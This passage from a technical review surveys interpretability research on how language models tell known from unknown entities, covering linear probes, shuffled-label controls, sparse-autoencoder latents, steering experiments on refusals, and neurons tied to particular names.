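Brzezinka shuffled the famous and invented labels at random and reran the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layer and measure. The best score on shuffled labels still averaged around 0.65. The 95th percentile was 0.70 to 0.72 for the concentration measures and 0.72 to 0.74 for the probe. Brzezinka requires a real result to exceed these values rather than 0.5. None of the 10,000 shuffles for the concentration measures or the 1,000 for the probe scored as high as the true labels.

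Many shuffles are needed because the floor depends on the rare high scores. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), an earlier study of geographical knowledge, shuffled its labels ten times and averaged the results. The average is a fair estimate of a typical chance score, but if it were 0.65, a result of 0.70 would look better than it is, because some shuffles score above the average.

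The floor shows that selection alone could not have produced Brzezinka's results, but not how much selection inflated them. To estimate the inflation, Brzezinka split the names randomly into two halves, chose the layer using one half, scored it on the other, and repeated this 200 times. The table compares the two sets of AUROCs for athletes.

| Model | Probe, best layer | Probe, layer chosen on other names | Better concentration measure, best layer | Same, chosen on other names |
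|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.946 | 0.928 |
| 4.5B | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.968 |
| 7B | 0.990 | 0.977 | 0.957 | 0.940 |
| 11B | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The scores drop by less than 0.02, so selection explains very little of the separation. It would matter much more for a weaker signal.

### Depth, and transfer between kinds of entity

In all four Bielik models, the probe's AUROC rises steeply between about 15% and 30% of the way through the layers (roughly layers 9 to 18 in the 60-layer model) and then stays near its maximum. This fits Geva and colleagues' finding that early MLP layers add information associated with a name to the model's representation of the end of that name, although they studied different models and only facts that the models got right.

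The concentration measures fluctuate from layer to layer, but with entropy, all four models come close to their best scores between 48% and 77% of the depth. IPR has no such shared range, so knowing which layer works for one model helps little in choosing a layer for another.

Brzezinka then trained probes on one kind of entity and tested them on another. A probe that had learned only the quirks of athletes' names should fail on writers. Among the three groups of people, the probes transferred almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.998. Across all pairs of domains, the average was 0.99 for the smallest model and between 0.92 and 0.96 for the others. The worst results came from probes trained on cities, one of which scored 0.64 on athletes.

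Part of the drop arose because the question about cities differed from the question about people. When Brzezinka used the same wording for cities and writers, probes trained on writers separated famous cities from invented ones almost without error. Probes trained on cities still did worse on writers, with an AUROC of 0.98 in the smallest model but 0.82 in the two largest. Brzezinka suggests that cities form a tighter cluster in the activations, so a probe fitted to them generalises less well, but did not test this.

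Good transfer is evidence that the probe isn't relying on a quirk of one list. But the same person made all four lists by the same method, so invented names of every kind could share some oddity, and a probe that detects it would transfer too.

The signal is also spread widely over the models' attention heads. Brzezinka measured how evenly each head divided its attention among the prompt's tokens, then ranked the heads by how well this measure separated famous names from invented ones. Only one or two heads ranked in the top 20 in all four domains. A small recognition circuit could still exist, because its effects could spread to many heads in later layers.

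### Gemma 4

The signal was weaker in the two Gemma 4 models than in Bielik. Averaged over the four domains, the probe's AUROC for famous against invented names was 0.85 in the smaller model (E4B) and 0.91 in the larger (12B). The better concentration measure gave 0.83 and 0.91. Scores improved with model size in Gemma but had little room to improve in Bielik, where even the smallest model scored close to 1.0.

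The averages do not show how much scores differed between domains. The concentration measures scored 0.92 to 1.00 on cities and writers, but 0.66 to 0.87 on athletes and musicians, whose fame is more local. The lowest score, 0.66, is below the floor of about 0.70 that Brzezinka calculated for the Bielik models, so at least one of these results may be no better than chance.

Transfer between domains was also weaker, averaging 0.74 and 0.77. Brzezinka attributes this to the weak signal for people in Gemma, which seems reasonable, since a probe can't transfer a distinction it hardly detected. Because some of the "famous" names are borderline for Gemma, Brzezinka relies more on comparing famous names with obscure real ones, where the probe averaged 0.94 in both models.

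### Other languages and larger models

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*. They collected questions about real and invented entities in English, Chinese, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, with about 1,200 test questions per language. The invented entities included people, places, organisations, events and works of art. Linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B correctly classified between 93% (Thai) and 97% (English) of the questions.

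The team made its training questions about invented entities by replacing a name in existing questions with an invented one. This can leave an awkward sentence, and a probe might detect the awkwardness instead of the unfamiliar name. GPT-4o wrote most of the test questions about invented entities, basing them on a short story it had written about each one, so awkward replacements can't explain the probes' good results on those questions. The probes might still have picked up on a difference in style, because the questions about real entities came from existing collections. The results also don't show how well the probes did on people alone.

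Xiao and colleagues tested transfer between languages mainly with false-premise questions, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" Both names are famous, so a model has to detect that they don't belong together. Probes transferred best in the middle and upper-middle layers, across models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Even at the best layer, the accuracy of a probe trained on English questions fell from 89% to 79% on Khmer ones. Shifting one language's activations by the difference between the two languages' averages closed much of the gap between languages. These results only suggest that familiarity with a name might transfer in the same way, because detecting a false premise requires some knowledge of how two entities are related.

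*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B could flag names, dates and citations that the model had made up while writing. This is useful for detecting errors, but it concerns invented names in a model's answer, not in the question. A model that writes a false citation may still recognize the author it names. Outside researchers can't run any of these tests on closed commercial models, because probes need access to the activations.

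### Control tasks

A probe may perform well because the activations contain the information or because the probe is good at memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. Since the tags are random, the probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag.

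Selectivity is the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the second could also learn an almost arbitrary set of labels.

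This method needs some adjustment for lists of names. A common word occurs many times, so a probe can memorise its random tag in training and use it again in the test. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can do no better than chance on words absent from the training data. Each name in Brzezinka's lists occurs only once, so every test name is new to the probe. The probe therefore can't predict random labels better than chance, and the control task becomes the same as shuffling the labels.

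Shuffling the labels rules out luck as the explanation for a probe's accuracy, but not spelling, because it breaks the labels' connection to spelling as well as to familiarity. A probe that detected only odd spelling would also do well on the true labels and badly on shuffled ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property in question, which is too strong a claim for names.

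A more demanding control shuffles the labels only within groups of similar items. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applied this control to probes that predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from early steps succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting which step an activation came from. The study therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same step. The true labels still gave a higher AUROC than the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

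A researcher could shuffle the labels only among names with the same number of tokens. Each length would keep its share of famous names, so a probe that relied on length alone would do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the true ones. A probe that did better on the true labels would have to be using something besides length. The same approach would work for nationality or for how common a surname is if each group had enough names, but with 84 names, some groups would be too small.

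### What 84 names can establish

The probe on the 4.5-billion-parameter Bielik model separated famous from invented athletes perfectly, and Brzezinka reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.000 to 1.000. The interval comes from resampling the same 84 names with the layer fixed. Because the probe separates the full list perfectly, it also separates every resample perfectly, so the interval must have zero width. As a rough guide to the uncertainty, a probe with a fixed cut-off that misclassified 7% of all invented names would still have about a 5% chance of getting 42 in a row right.

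The comparison is also easy because the names are at opposite ends of the scale of fame. A harder test would include names at every level, as Alper and colleagues did for image models.

A perfect score also doesn't show what the probe has detected. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on 50 questions about invented entities and 50 about real ones. A linear probe separated the two sets perfectly from layer 5 of 26 onwards. But the invented names were obviously fake (one question asks for the capital of "Norlandia"), and the team could correctly classify 83% of the questions from the length of the vector that represents the entity's token before the first layer. At that stage the model has not yet combined the tokens of a name or retrieved anything about the entity.

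Galeone and colleagues also found two different directions in the activations that each separated the groups almost perfectly. One was the difference between the average activations for invented and real entities. The other was the difference between the model's output weights for cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", and confident ones, such as "The". The two directions are nearly at right angles, so neither can be called the single direction for recognition. When the team added the first direction to the activations, the model declined fewer questions and made up more answers, even though that direction had separated invented from real entities without error.

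## Features that fire on known or unknown names, and what happens when they are changed

Researchers train a probe on names they have labelled, to find a direction that separates the labelled groups. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions from a model's activations without labels, and researchers can then search those directions for ones related to recognition. Ferrando and colleagues used an SAE to find the direction that made Gemma invent an answer about Wilson Brown.

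An SAE is a small, separate network. It takes an activation vector $x$ and rebuilds it approximately from a few entries in its dictionary:

$$a(x) = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{SAE}(x) = a(x)W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation computes a score for every entry. JumpReLU sets a score to zero if it is below that entry's threshold $\theta$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so with a threshold of 2, a score of 1.5 becomes 0 and a score of 3 stays 3. The second equation multiplies each remaining score by the entry's direction, which is a row of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results. Researchers call each entry a latent and its final score the latent's activation. A latent fires when its activation is above zero.

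Training the SAE means minimising

$$\lVert x - \mathrm{SAE}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second is the number of latents that fire, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, so the SAE has to rebuild each vector from only a few directions. Researchers hope each direction will then correspond to one recognisable property of the text. The formula doesn't guarantee this, so they have to check what a latent responds to after training.

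### Choosing a latent

Ferrando and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2. They ran the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models on their Wikidata players, films, cities and songs, and recorded which latents fired at the last token of each name. A latent's separation score is the share of known entities on which it fires minus the share of unknown ones:

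$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

For latents that detect unknown entities, the score is the firing rate on unknown entities minus the rate on known ones. If a latent that detects known entities fires on 65 of 100 known players and 15 of 100 unknown players, its score for players is 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50. The score does not depend on how strongly the latent fires. A classifier that used only whether the latent fired would have an AUROC of $0.5 + s/2$, where $s$ is the score, or 0.75 in this example.

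A latent that works only for basketball players might be detecting something about basketball. The team therefore calculated the score separately for each type of entity and ranked latents by their lowest score. The table illustrates this with two imaginary latents.

| | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
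| Latent B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

Latent A has the better average, but the method selects latent B because it is useful for every type of entity. The team also excluded latents that fired on more than 2% of random tokens from a large text collection, since these are not specific to names. It chose the latents using half of the entities and kept the rest for tuning and testing.

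In the 2-billion-parameter model, the best separation scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The latents with the highest minimum scores were also in the middle layers. The 9-billion-parameter model had a similar pattern, and so did Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for which the team used a different collection of SAEs. The result is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one model or one collection of SAEs.

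The top latents respond to the names of films and songs as well as people. The known latent in the smaller Gemma model fires on LeBron James, the film *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown latent fires on Wilson Brown, "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

### How well the latents separate entities

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same two latents on 800 entities that Ferrando and colleagues had set aside. The known latent had an AUROC of 0.874 and the unknown latent 0.745, which means the unknown latent misorders about one in four pairs of a known and an unknown entity. That is much worse than the nearly perfect probes on Brzezinka's Polish names, but this task is harder because the unknown entities are real and the model may have read about some of them.

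*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, a 2026 workshop paper by Vicentino, makes a fairer comparison by testing both methods on the same entities. It repeated the search on Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model trained to reason step by step. The best latent had an AUROC of 0.814, and a linear probe had 0.887. The confidence intervals overlap, so the probe may not be better, but the SAE offers no advantage as a classifier. Vicentino argues that the SAE's contribution is interpretability. Researchers can look up which other texts make a single latent fire, which is harder to do for a probe's weighted sum.

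The next table shows how often Ferrando and colleagues' latents fired on the 283 songs released after the knowledge cutoff:

| Latent | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| Unknown | 53% | 55% | 76% |

In both Gemma models, the unknown latent failed to fire on nearly half of the titles. Reused titles may explain part of this, but a model that declined only when this latent fired would still answer questions about many unfamiliar songs.

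### Unknown people or unfamiliar strings

The unknown latent also fires on "Michael Joordan", which could be correct, since no well-known person has that name. But most readers would see a misspelling of Michael Jordan, and the latent may be responding to an unusual sequence of letters. Spelling can't explain why it fires on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", where every word is ordinary. All three names do contain something unexpected, though, such as "Submarine" after "Turquoise".

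Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the latents merely track how predictable a token is. They compared each latent's activation with the probability the model had given the current token, using a large sample of web text. The correlations were between 0.00 and 0.07 in all three models, so they concluded that predictability alone could not explain the latents.

This test is weaker than the low correlations suggest, because the latents fire so rarely. Suppose a latent is simply on or off, is on for 0.5% of tokens, and the average probability is 0.3 lower for those tokens. If the probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.4, the correlation is

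$$-\frac{0.3}{0.4} \times \sqrt{0.005 \times 0.995} \approx -0.05$$

A drop of 0.3 would be a large effect, but the correlation would look negligible. Ferrando and colleagues found that tokens where the unknown latent fires tend to be less predictable than average, though they describe the difference as modest. The sample also includes all kinds of tokens, while the question is about names.

A better test would separate how well known a person is from how common their name looks. It could compare the basketball player Giannis Antetokounmpo, who is famous but has a surname that is rare in English text, with the many obscure players who have names as plain as Wilson Brown. If the unknown latent fired on Antetokounmpo and not on the obscure players, it would be tracking unfamiliar strings rather than unknown people.

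### Steering the chat model

To test whether a latent affects what the model answers, Ferrando and colleagues added its direction $d_j$ to the residual stream while the model ran, which researchers call steering:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d_j$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change, which the team made at the last token of the entity's name and at the formatting tokens after the question. The team used the chat version of Gemma because Google had trained it to decline when it lacks information. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities and counted refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases, such as a statement that the model has no access to real-time information.

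Without steering, Gemma 2 2B declined some questions about every type of entity. When the team added the unknown latent's direction, the model declined nearly all of them. The same change made it decline to answer about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known latent's direction produced the invented answer about Wilson Brown, but reduced refusals only slightly over the whole test.

The team then removed the unknown latent's direction from the model altogether. If $d$ is a row vector of length 1, it replaced every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with

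$$W^{\text{new}} = W - W d^{\top} d$$

This subtracts the part of each row parallel to $d$. If $d$ is (1, 0) and a row is (3, 4), the new row is (0, 4). After the change, no component could write in that direction, and refusals fell sharply. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the direction plays a crucial role in knowledge refusal.

They repeated the steering with ten random latents from the same layer at the same strength. A large push in any direction can disturb a model, so this baseline is needed to show that the unknown latent in particular causes the refusals. The baseline does not show that the model uses the latent to decide when to decline, since a model could be sensitive to a direction that it hardly uses when it isn't steered.

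The SAEs were trained on the base model, before chat training, yet the directions also affected the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training connected an existing mechanism for recognising entities to refusals. This is plausible, since a base model benefits from predicting different text after known and unknown names, but the experiment would give the same result if chat training had only made refusals sensitive to the direction.

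The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Llama. The chat version of Llama already declined so many questions about unknown entities that the team also tested it on known ones. Adding the unknown latent's direction increased refusals, and removing it from the weights reduced them. Adding the known latent's direction, however, did not reduce refusals.

### How large the push was

Ferrando and colleagues used values of $\alpha$ between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual-stream vector. If the added direction is at right angles to a vector of length 1, the new vector has a length of

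$$\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.24$$

and 80% of its squared length comes from the addition. Gemma's layers rescale the vector before they use it, so they receive the original content at only about 45% of its usual strength. This is a much bigger change than slightly raising the model's estimate that a name is unfamiliar.

In one of the team's own examples, the model responds unevenly as $\alpha$ increases. Leo Barnhorst was a real basketball player, but Gemma 2 2B has no information about him and gives his birthplace as Berlin. At $\alpha = 200$ it replies that it has no access to such details, and at 400 that it can't find anyone by that name. At 500, still within the range used in the main experiment, it describes him as a professional soccer player. At 700 it outputs a request for the correct spelling, and from 800 it mostly writes about a "Leo Barnhart".

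### Attention to the name

Besides refusals, Ferrando and colleagues studied whether the latents interfere with the retrieval of facts. They first used activation patching to locate the attention heads that matter for retrieval. This means copying activations from a prompt about a known entity into one about an unknown entity and measuring how much the answer changes. Two of the important heads in Gemma 2 2B are head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20. They promote words such as "Raptors", "Clippers" and "NBA" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, and "Jamaican" and "reggae" for the song "Boombastic".

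An attention head sets how much it takes from a token by comparing a vector from the current position, the query, with a vector computed from that token, the key. Changing the residual stream at the end of a name changes its key, so a latent there could make later heads attend to the name more or less. Adding the unknown latent's direction reduced these heads' attention to the name, even for known entities, and adding the known latent's direction increased it.

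The team compared these changes with the effects of ten random latents on 100 prompts. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons were statistically significant.

| Model | Known latent raises attention more | Unknown latent lowers attention more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The top unknown latent in the 9-billion-parameter model had almost no distinctive effect, though the second-best had a larger effect than nine of the ten random latents. These average attention scores came from gentler steering ($\alpha = 100$ in the Gemma models) than the refusals did, so they are better evidence that the latents could affect retrieval in ordinary use. But a lower attention score doesn't by itself make a model decline to answer, because the model could retrieve fewer facts and make up the rest.

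### The yes-or-no question

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect the model's answers about its own knowledge. They asked it "Are you sure you know the player …? Answer yes or no." and replaced "player" for other types of entity. They then subtracted the model's logit for "No" from its logit for "Yes". Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token.

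Adding the unknown latent's direction to questions about known entities lowered the difference, and adding the known latent's direction to questions about unknown entities raised it. The second effect was slight, perhaps partly because Gemma tends to answer yes anyway. Results were similar in the larger Gemma. The same latents can therefore influence both whether the model refuses to answer and whether it explicitly claims to know an entity. However, the model's bias towards "Yes" shows that without steering they do little to make that claim accurate.

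### Testing values that occur naturally

Steering along the unknown latent's direction can make Gemma decline to answer. To test whether Gemma relies on this latent in normal operation, Che and Li set it to values it takes on ordinary prompts.

They first repeated the published steering with $\alpha = 400$ on 400 questions about unknown entities. When they identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, the refusal rate was 92.3%, close to the original result. They then had a language model classify the answers using a fixed rubric that counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained no substantive reply. Its classifications agreed well with those of two human annotators. On this measure, steering raised the refusal rate from 33.0% to 79.0%. The effect is still large, but the phrase search had counted many responses that expressed doubt and then gave an answer.

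Before steering, the latent's score at the end of a name had a median of 4.8 and never exceeded 31.7. The published steering pushed it to about 118. Che and Li asked 400 new questions and set the latent to one of two values, at the last token of the name only:

| Setting | Latent's value | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Median 4.8 | 37.0% |
| High but natural | 15.5 | 38.5% |
| As high as the published steering | 117.8 | 49.0% |

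Setting the latent to its natural value, near its 95th percentile, raised refusals by only 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to the extreme value raised them by 12 points, compared with 46 for the full steering. Ferrando and colleagues also changed the formatting tokens after the question, and much of their effect may come from those tokens. They are close to the start of the answer, so changing them could directly affect the model's opening words.

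By Che and Li's figures, each unit of $\alpha$ raises the latent by only about 0.28, because the SAE reads and writes a latent along different directions. The gentler steering in the attention experiments, at $\alpha = 100$, would raise the latent by about 28, to near the top of its natural range. The finding about attention is therefore less open to this criticism than the finding about refusals.

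Che and Li also paired 148 questions about known entities with 148 of the same kind about unknown ones. Gemma declined to answer 45 of the known-entity questions and 86 of the unknown-entity ones, a difference of 41. They then copied the unknown latent's value from each unknown-entity prompt into its known-entity partner. If the latent accounted for the whole difference, refusals in the known group would have risen by 41, but they rose by 5, or 12% of the difference. Copying values in the opposite direction reduced refusals in the unknown group by 3, or 7%.

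The table compares both latents with a direction that Che and Li computed from the average activations for known and unknown entities. The percentages are shares of the natural difference in refusals.

| Copied value | Unknown into known | Known into unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown latent, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known latent, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Average difference, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
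| Average difference, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

With only 148 pairs, the estimates for the latents are imprecise. The interval for the unknown latent runs from −10% to 34%, so it could account for a third of the difference or none of it. The estimates for the average direction are clearer. In Llama, copying the value for an unknown entity into a known prompt nearly reproduced the usual refusals, but copying a known value into an unknown prompt prevented few of them. Llama may represent unfamiliarity in several places, so the others can still cause a refusal when one is changed. In Gemma, copying the known value into an unknown prompt had the larger effect.

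The difference between the latents and the average direction matters for interpreting the original study, because a single SAE latent captures little of the familiarity information that seems to affect refusals in both models. An SAE may divide one signal among many latents, and a search by separation score finds the latent that best separates known from unknown names, which may not be the one that most affects the answer.

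This seems to conflict with the removal experiment, in which refusals fell sharply without any extreme push. Che and Li did not repeat that experiment, but another of their tests suggests that the result may depend on how much of the model is changed. They removed a different direction, for refusing instructions in general, and refusals fell by 5 percentage points when they removed it from one token at one layer, compared with 45 points when they removed it from every token at every layer. Ferrando and colleagues' change to the weights also affected the whole model, and it deleted everything written along the direction they targeted, including any information unrelated to whether a name is known.

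A final test used different names for the same thing. Over 500 pairs, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when a question used a common name, such as the video game title *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when it used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole vector from the end of the common name into the prompt with the rare name recovered almost all of this gain, while copying only the known latent's value recovered none. People also have nicknames and maiden names, so a similar test on people should be easy to build.

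### Results with other features

Other attempts to control refusals with single features have mostly failed. Galeone and colleagues found a different latent, in layer 22 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, that fired on 88% of their invented entities and none of the real ones. Amplifying it by up to 50 times did not change how often the model declined to answer. The invented names were obviously fake, so the latent may have detected their odd form, which the model could represent without connecting it to refusals.

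In Qwen3.6-27B, Vicentino found that steering with one latent had no effect on refusals. Switching off 200 latents together, about 0.3% of the dictionary, had a far larger effect than switching off 200 random ones. But when a second language model graded the answers, wrong answers about known entities had risen from 62% to 77% and correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero. Vicentino concludes that the change made the model invent more, so the effect on refusals is not good evidence of a mechanism that regulates them. The results also call for caution because the model answered only 8% correctly before the change, which is low for entities it supposedly knows.

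*entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but reproduce what an MLP layer does to its input. It found 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for an invented "Michael Batkin". Adding them to the prompt about Batkin at twice their normal strength raised the model's probability that he plays basketball from 3.4% to 12.5%. At five times their normal strength, the probability fell to 1.6%. The set probably includes features for basketball itself, so the increase shows that facts about Jordan can be transferred to another name, but not that the model has a general signal for familiarity.

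Removing features gave a less impressive result. Removing the 4,697 features lowered the probability of "basketball" for Jordan by about 30 percentage points, but removing equally many random features had almost the same effect. The post also removed 106 features shared by Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein, which lowered the probability by 1.8 points. Removing 535 random features lowered it by 7.0 points, but this comparison is unfair because the sets differ in size. Per feature, the shared ones had a slightly larger effect.

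Part of the problem may come from the SAEs themselves. Che and Li cite work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn different features. If so, a latent for unknown entities in one dictionary may have no exact counterpart in another, and researchers would need to repeat the search with several dictionaries before treating the latent as part of the model. Evidence on steering with SAEs is also mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) cites one study in which SAEs helped find better steering directions and another in which they could not compete with other methods.

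Steering can still reduce invented answers. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, used sparse projections to find directions related to made-up facts about unknown entities, and report that these can change a model's behaviour with little disruption. Yang, Qiu and colleagues, in *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, trained the effect of steering into a model's weights, so nobody has to monitor and adjust its activations while it runs. Either method may be enough for a developer who wants fewer invented biographies, even if those directions played no part in when the unmodified model declined to answer.

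## Neurons and circuits that handle particular people

The known latent in Gemma fires on both LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", so at most it indicates that the model has learned about the person or thing named. To answer a question about James, the model also needs a representation specific to him. Researchers have looked for such representations in single neurons, clusters of activations and circuits, which are groups of connected features that together produce a behaviour.

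### From the parts of a name to a person

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to work out how the open model Pythia 2.8B gets from an athlete's name to the athlete's sport. They studied 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and used Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan as examples.

The simplest idea the team tested was that individual neurons respond to a combination of first name and surname, and add everything the model has learned about that person to the residual stream. If so, the same neurons should matter for every fact about Jordan. The team chose nine facts that Pythia had learned about him, including his sport, the film *Space Jam* and his shirt number, 23. They replaced each neuron's activation, one at a time, with its average over all the athletes and measured how much this impaired the model's recall of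 each fact. A neuron's effect on one fact was almost uncorrelated with its effect on another. Only the effects on the year of his NBA draft and the year he played at the Olympics were moderately correlated, perhaps because both answers are years.

The team also considered a two-step process, which they call hash and lookup. A small calculation shows why a model might need two steps. Let $m$, $j$, $t$ and $d$ be vectors for "Michael", "Jordan", "Tim" and "Duncan", each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. A neuron that should respond to both basketball players could use the sum $w = m + j + t + d$ as its input weights. But it would respond just as strongly to Michael Duncan as to Michael Jordan:

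$$w \cdot (m + j) = 2 \qquad\qquad w \cdot (m + d) = 2$$

Hashing would solve this by giving each full name a new vector $h$ at right angles to the vectors of all other full names, even those that share a first or last name. A later neuron could then detect basketball players with the weights $w = h_{\text{Michael Jordan}} + h_{\text{Tim Duncan}}$. Its response would be 1 for each of these two players and 0 for Michael Duncan.

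A pure hash only has to keep names apart, so it works equally well on any name. If the early layers did nothing but hash names, they would treat known and unknown names alike, and a probe could not predict an athlete's sport until the lookup began. The probe's accuracy would then rise sharply.

Neither prediction fully held. MLP output differed between known and unknown names even in the second layer, which Pythia does not need to work out the sport. That layer seems to help later attention heads detect whether a name belongs to an athlete, and so whether to retrieve a sport. The probe's accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a bigger jump between layers 4 and 5.

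The early layers partly separate combinations of names. On a scale from 0%, where a layer only adds up contributions from the two parts of a name, to 100%, where it breaks that pattern completely, most of the MLP layers were at 60% to 70%. Nanda and colleagues had not expected a pure hash, because training would tend to make known names stand out more, but they concede that a partial version of the hashing hypothesis is very hard to disprove. After six or seven person-months of full-time work, they essentially gave up on explaining individual neurons. They recommend treating the early layers as a table that converts a name of several tokens into one vector.

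The failed prediction is the most useful result for studying recognition. Pythia processes known names differently from unknown ones within its first few layers, before it has finished retrieving even a basic fact such as the person's sport.

### Computing a list of known names

If an early neuron responds to names that a model has learned, a researcher can calculate which names would activate it. The LessWrong post that began with only a few known entities did this for GPT-2 Small. The model has 50,257 tokens, which form about 2.5 billion possible pairs, and the post looked among these for pairs that the model treats as known.

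The method uses two parts of the model's first layer. Attention head 7 attends strongly from the second token of a known pair to the first, but spreads its attention over the previous five or so tokens when the pair is unfamiliar. Neuron 2946 typically has an activation of about 2 on known pairs and very little on unknown ones. The search has two steps:

1. For each possible second token, keep only the first tokens that head 7 attends to much more than average. About a million pairs remain, or 0.04% of the total.
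2. Calculate from the weights how much each remaining pair would activate neuron 2946, and keep those above a threshold.

The list of pairs includes Elizabeth Warren, Tony Blair and Aaron Rodgers, as well as Harry Potter, Hong Kong and ice cream. At least half of the pairs looked real to the author, which is impressive for a method that starts from nearly every possible combination and needs no collection of text.

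The errors also show that the first layer can't reliably match first names to famous surnames. When a surname belongs to somebody famous, about five different first tokens combine with it to make a pair that the layer treats as known. The published list includes "Serge Bryant", "Serge Johnson", "Kend Griffin" and "Quant Lynch". The author guesses that first names contribute strongly to the neuron because they occur in so many known names. The attention head should filter out the wrong combinations, but it compares tokens using only 64 dimensions, too few to store an exact list of pairs.

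Other entries, such as "Call Duty" and "Ghost Shell", are titles with words missing. The head can look back several tokens, so it may be detecting words that often occur near each other, whether or not they form a name.

These errors matter for test sets that recombine real names, because an invented name that pairs a common first name with a famous surname could pass as known. Later layers may correct the mistake, but the post includes no test of this. It also covers only two-token names in a small model from 2019, and the neuron misses some names that the model knows.

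### Neurons for famous people

In neuroscience, a "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical neuron that responds to one particular person or thing, such as somebody's grandmother. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for the equivalent in seven language models. They used 200 popular entities from PopQA, including 48 that they class as people. They got their clearest results with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B.

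To find a candidate neuron for Donald Trump, the team gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They converted each activation into a $z$-score, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from the neuron's average on 399 generic prompts. Each neuron then received a stability score:

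$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

A neuron with $z$-scores of 9, 10 and 11 on three prompts has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 0.82, so it scores 122. A neuron with $z$-scores of 5, 5 and 20 has the same mean but scores only 14. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate for that person. For 99% of the 200 entities, this candidate was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

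Yona and colleagues list 100 prompt templates but report using two prompts per entity, which they acknowledge can make individual results unstable. With two prompts, a weak neuron can get a higher score than a strong one because its two $z$-scores happen to be nearly equal. For example, $z$-scores of 3.00 and 3.01 give a score of about 1,800, while 9 and 10 give only about 180.

The score also doesn't compare a neuron's response to one person with its response to others. One neuron scored highest for both Troy and Helen of Troy, another for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and a third for both Japan and the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end in the same word, so these neurons may be responding to that word. However, Mexico and New Mexico have different top neurons.

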